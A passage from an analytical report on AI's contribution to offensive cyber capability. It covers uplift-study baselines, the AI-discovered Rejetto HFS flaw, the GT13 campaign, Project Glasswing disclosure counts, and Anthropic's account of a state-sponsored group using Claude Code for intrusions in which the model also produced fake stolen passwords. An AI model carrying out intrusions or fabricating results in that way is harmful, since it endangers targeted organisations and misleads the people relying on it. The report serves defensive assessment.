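| Google DeepMind's challenges | No: it tests one model | Not applicable | Yes: 1,270 attempts | Yes: completed challenges | Yes: newly written |

The assessments are strongest on verification, because a completed task is harder to exaggerate than a list of crashes. Their main weakness is the baseline, since none describes a control group that had no AI but had fuzzers and binary-analysis tools and knew how to use them. RAND's summary says only that its control groups had no access to AI, and *Script Kiddie Uplift* gave its control group internet access. The experts AISI timed are the closest to such a group, but AISI used their times to grade task difficulty, and its account doesn't list their tools.

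This omission could greatly exaggerate the uplift in finding flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, ordinary fuzzers found 34 of the 63 prepared flaws. If people with AI found 40 of them and people with only a search engine found five, the measured uplift would be 35 flaws. Compared with people whose fuzzer found 34, it would be six.

It probably matters less for difficult exploits, where the realistic baseline is a skilled person rather than a tool. A trial of such exploits would need to recruit specialists and give them weeks instead of the eight hours RAND's participants had.

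A baseline for novices is harder to choose, since many could not set up a fuzzer themselves. A trial could give one group a link to a free fuzzer, a second group a fuzzer already set up for the target, and a third group an AI agent. If the third group did much better than the first but no better than the second, the agent's main contribution to discovery would be setting up and running existing tools.

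## Has the added capability reached real attacks?

By December 2026, attackers had exploited at least one flaw that researchers had found with AI. A security company also believed that the attackers in one large campaign were running AI agents. But the public evidence doesn't show that AI gave those attackers an exploit they couldn't have obtained without it.

A laboratory test measures what a model can do when a researcher sets it a task. It can't show whether real attackers have a comparable model and choose to use it, or how well they do against a monitored network. Records of real attacks can show this, but they have no control group and leave out every attack that nobody noticed. A victim's logs show which commands arrived, but usually not whether a person or an AI agent wrote them.

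### What an attacker needs after the exploit works

An exploit for the photo viewer is useless until somebody opens the malicious picture. If the attacker sends it by email, then

victims = messages sent × share delivered × share opened in the viewer × share of viewers unpatched × reliability of the exploit

Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 messages and mail filters let 30% through. One recipient in ten opens the picture in the viewer, half of those have not installed the latest update, and the exploit works 60% of the time. The attacker takes over 90 computers. If the exploit worked 90% of the time, the total would rise to 135. If it still worked 60% of the time but 95% of users had installed the update, the total would fall to nine.

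An attacker can compromise a server without anyone opening anything, but must be able to reach it. In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw that let them log in as an administrator on management servers made by Check Point, a firewall vendor. These servers control all the firewalls in an organisation. According to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026), attackers can exploit the flaw only if the owner has left the server reachable and has not restricted which computers may connect to it.

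Once inside, the attacker still has to find something valuable and avoid detection. Horizon3, a company that sells automated security testing, argued in August 2026 that AI is speeding up vulnerability discovery but that breaches still depend on what attackers can do after the first compromise. The claim is true, though it also suits Horizon3, whose product tests those later steps. But results from AISI's simulated networks suggest that the strongest agents can now carry out many of those steps too, at least when nobody is trying to stop them.

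### Why exploitation rates don't reveal AI's contribution

Most published vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2019 that attackers had exploited about 5.5% of the roughly 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. The true share was probably higher, because they could count only attacks that someone had detected.

A change in this share would be hard to interpret now that AI is adding to the number of published flaws. Suppose researchers publish 40,000 flaws a year and attackers exploit 2,000 of them, or 5%. If defenders using AI then publish another 40,000 a year and attackers exploit 400 of those, attackers are using 20% more flaws, but the share has fallen to 3%.

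The speed of exploitation is also hard to interpret. Mandiant reported that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. That fall came before AI agents could build difficult exploits. Attackers may have had more public exploit code to copy, or defenders may have become better at noticing early attacks. The same causes could explain a further fall today.

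The interval also depends on who finds a flaw first. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* (2026) records an attack on a Citrix network gateway on 24 September, before anyone had disclosed the flaw. When the developers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, published a fix for another flaw on 17 November, they said attackers were already exploiting the flaw. In both cases the interval was zero or less. The average interval will shrink if AI helps attackers find more zero-days, but it may grow if AI helps defenders find and disclose flaws before attackers know of them. If both happen, the average could stay the same.

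### Was the Rejetto flaw attacked within a day?

Rejetto HTTP File Server (HFS) is a program for sharing files over the web. When a user logs in, it gives them a signed cookie, a small piece of data that proves who they are. The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026) explains that HFS created its signing key with a predictable random-number generator. An outsider could therefore work out the key, pose as the administrator and use an ordinary administrative feature to run code on the server.

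This is a logic flaw, so finding it was most of the work. The source code of HFS is public, so the case provides little evidence about binaries.

Horizon3's *Disclosures* page says that its researchers used Mythos to find the weakness. Horizon3 adds that they got access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access. This is good evidence that AI took part in the discovery because it comes from the finders, though they also benefit from the publicity. It doesn't show how much of the work the model did alone.

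| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The developers of HFS release a repaired version |
| 13 July | The flaw appears in public vulnerability records |
| Late September | An independent researcher publishes a working exploit |
| 30 September | Horizon3 publishes its technical account |
| 1 October | The security company VulnCheck detects the first known attempts to exploit the flaw |
| Early October | A group of attackers takes over an HFS server |
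| 30 November | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited |

The claim that attackers struck within a day is true only if the count starts from Horizon3's technical account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives 13 July as the publication date, so the first known attempts came 80 days after disclosure. The attempts also came within days of the exploit's public release, and nobody can tell whether the exploit or Horizon3's account prompted them. VulnCheck described the early activity as "small-scale reconnaissance only", with a single internet address probing VulnCheck's decoy servers in Japan and the United States.

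Xiao and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that a strong model could have built an exploit from the July patch within hours. Either no attacker tried this or nobody noticed. HFS may have been too obscure to attract attackers until someone published the exploit.

AI may still have helped these attackers indirectly. Without Mythos, the flaw might have stayed unknown for years, since the RAND records suggest that people seldom rediscover one another's flaws quickly. Horizon3's discovery protected everyone who installed the update, but it also led to attackers getting a ready-made exploit for unpatched systems.

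### The group that took over the file server

A group that the security company GreyNoise calls GT13 made the most serious known use of the Rejetto flaw. GreyNoise's *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* (2026) describes attacks on at least 22 organisations between 17 October and 2 November. The group controlled 24 Check Point management servers, copied firewall databases and, in at least one case, switched off firewall rules.

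GreyNoise found that GT13 already had access to the Check Point servers when it took over the Rejetto file server, which it then used as a relay for stolen data. The Rejetto flaw therefore didn't let the group into its victims' networks, although the headline of The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026) could suggest it did. Another hijacked computer might have worked equally well as the relay.

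GreyNoise also believes that the group used AI agents for scanning, exploitation and writing tools. In November, The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026) described the AI use as only suspected in its headline. Six days later, The Hacker News wrote that GreyNoise had observed the group using AI-driven tools. ThreatRoundup more carefully calls this an unconfirmed assessment.

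GreyNoise had plenty of material to examine, including records of more than 1,400 network sessions and 1,200 files. Its judgement deserves some weight, but ordinary scripts can also produce fast, repetitive activity, and GreyNoise could not see which software issued the commands. The separate claims about this case therefore rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
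| Researchers found the Rejetto flaw with AI | The finders' own account | Strong |
| Attackers exploited it | Detections by VulnCheck and GreyNoise, and CISA's listing | Strong |
| GT13 used AI agents | GreyNoise's assessment of the group's activity | Moderate |
| GT13 used AI to write its Rejetto exploit | None made public, and a working exploit was already available | Unknown |
| AI gave GT13 a new way into Check Point servers | None; Check Point says the group adapted a public tool | Weak |

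The public tool came from Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that is much older than today's language models. Check Point had disclosed the flaw in July, when attackers were already using it. GT13 also tried flaws from 2020 to 2024 in other companies' products. A skilled group could have done all this without AI, though perhaps more slowly or against fewer victims. So any uplift was more likely in the number of attacks than in their difficulty. The automation also had limits, since ThreatRoundup reports that a task the group ran across all 24 servers failed.

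A company that runs a model can see much more of an attacker's work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including writing some exploit code, although the group relied mainly on standard security tools. The model's output also sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work.

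This is stronger evidence of AI's role than GreyNoise has for GT13, because Anthropic could examine records of how the group had used the model. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no such records with its developer, so the best-documented cases will tend to involve commercial models even if most attackers prefer downloadable ones.

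### 37,966 possible flaws and 629 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic expected the partners' work to include testing binaries without source code. It promised up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access.

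Early vulnerability counts were a poor guide to what the model had found. CSO Online (2026) reported in April that VulnCheck could publicly attribute only one confirmed vulnerability record to the project. But the project was then nine days old, and researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

Large totals can also mislead. When Anthropic announced in February that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, it described three of them. Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that two of the three did not seem to be in any released version. An attacker can do little with a flaw that has not reached users, although the best time to fix a flaw is before release.

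Anthropic (2026) now publishes a running count of what its models find in open-source software and what happens next. By 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
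| Known to have been patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a far better rate than that of the detectors discussed earlier. That figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It may not apply to the 31,590 findings that nobody had reviewed, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this check, and it warns that some may be false.

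Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. Some reports were days old, so the share should rise. Anthropic says human review also limits how fast it can disclose flaws, and that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they haven't had the capacity to report.

Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, describes a similar backlog in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Its Athena project had collected more than 40,000 findings from over 500 software projects and produced more than 2,000 patches. The company says responsible disclosure is the bottleneck and writing patches never was. But it had only about one patch for every 20 findings, so writing patches may also be a bottleneck, though many findings may not need a separate patch.

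Chainguard also found many flaws that developers had fixed in the newest version without announcing them. Security scanners don't warn about these flaws because there is no public record of them, and people keep running the old versions. A project's developers often won't fix a version they replaced years ago, so Chainguard publishes its own patches for people who can't upgrade yet. It still considers upgrading the lasting fix.

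Mozilla is better placed than most to handle reports of flaws because it has its own engineers and can deliver updates directly to users. It has repaired hundreds of flaws that AI helped to find in Firefox, but Ament and colleagues used its published fixes to build attacks before the repaired versions reached users. A volunteer project with the same number of reports would need longer to fix the flaws, and it might have no way to make users install the fixes.

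### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Fuzzing is the closest precedent. Attackers and defenders could use the same free fuzzers, but defenders had the source code, could add sanitizers and could test software before releasing it. Services such as OSS-Fuzz also gave defenders free computing. Fuzzing made many common programs harder to attack, though it never removed all the flaws.

Unlike a fuzzer, an AI agent can go on from a crash to develop an exploit, which helps attackers, or draft a fix, which helps defenders. Many AI findings, particularly logic flaws, also take maintainers longer to assess than a fuzzer's crash.

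Anthropic argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage, because the same models can repair old software and write new software with fewer flaws. Böhme and Falk's work on fuzzing gives this view some support, since an attacker who repeats a defender's search should find little that is new. But finding flaws first protects users only if someone repairs them. Suppose a defender uses a model to find 90 of a program's 100 flaws and repairs 12% of those 90. An attacker with the same model could still find and use about 79.

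The case that attackers will gain first rests on this delay. An attacker needs only one useful flaw and can act at once, while a defender has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else and then persuade people to install the update. Chainguard makes this argument in its article and is most worried about power grids, water systems and hospitals that run old software. The NCSC's warning is equally urgent. Anthropic also accepts the short-term danger, and gives it as the reason for letting defenders use Mythos Preview first.

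These positions are compatible if the outcome depends on how quickly each kind of software is fixed. Defenders have better prospects in a browser that updates itself, and attackers in equipment that its owners rarely update. A fix for HFS had been available for more than two months when GT13 looked for a server to use as a relay, and the group still found one without it.
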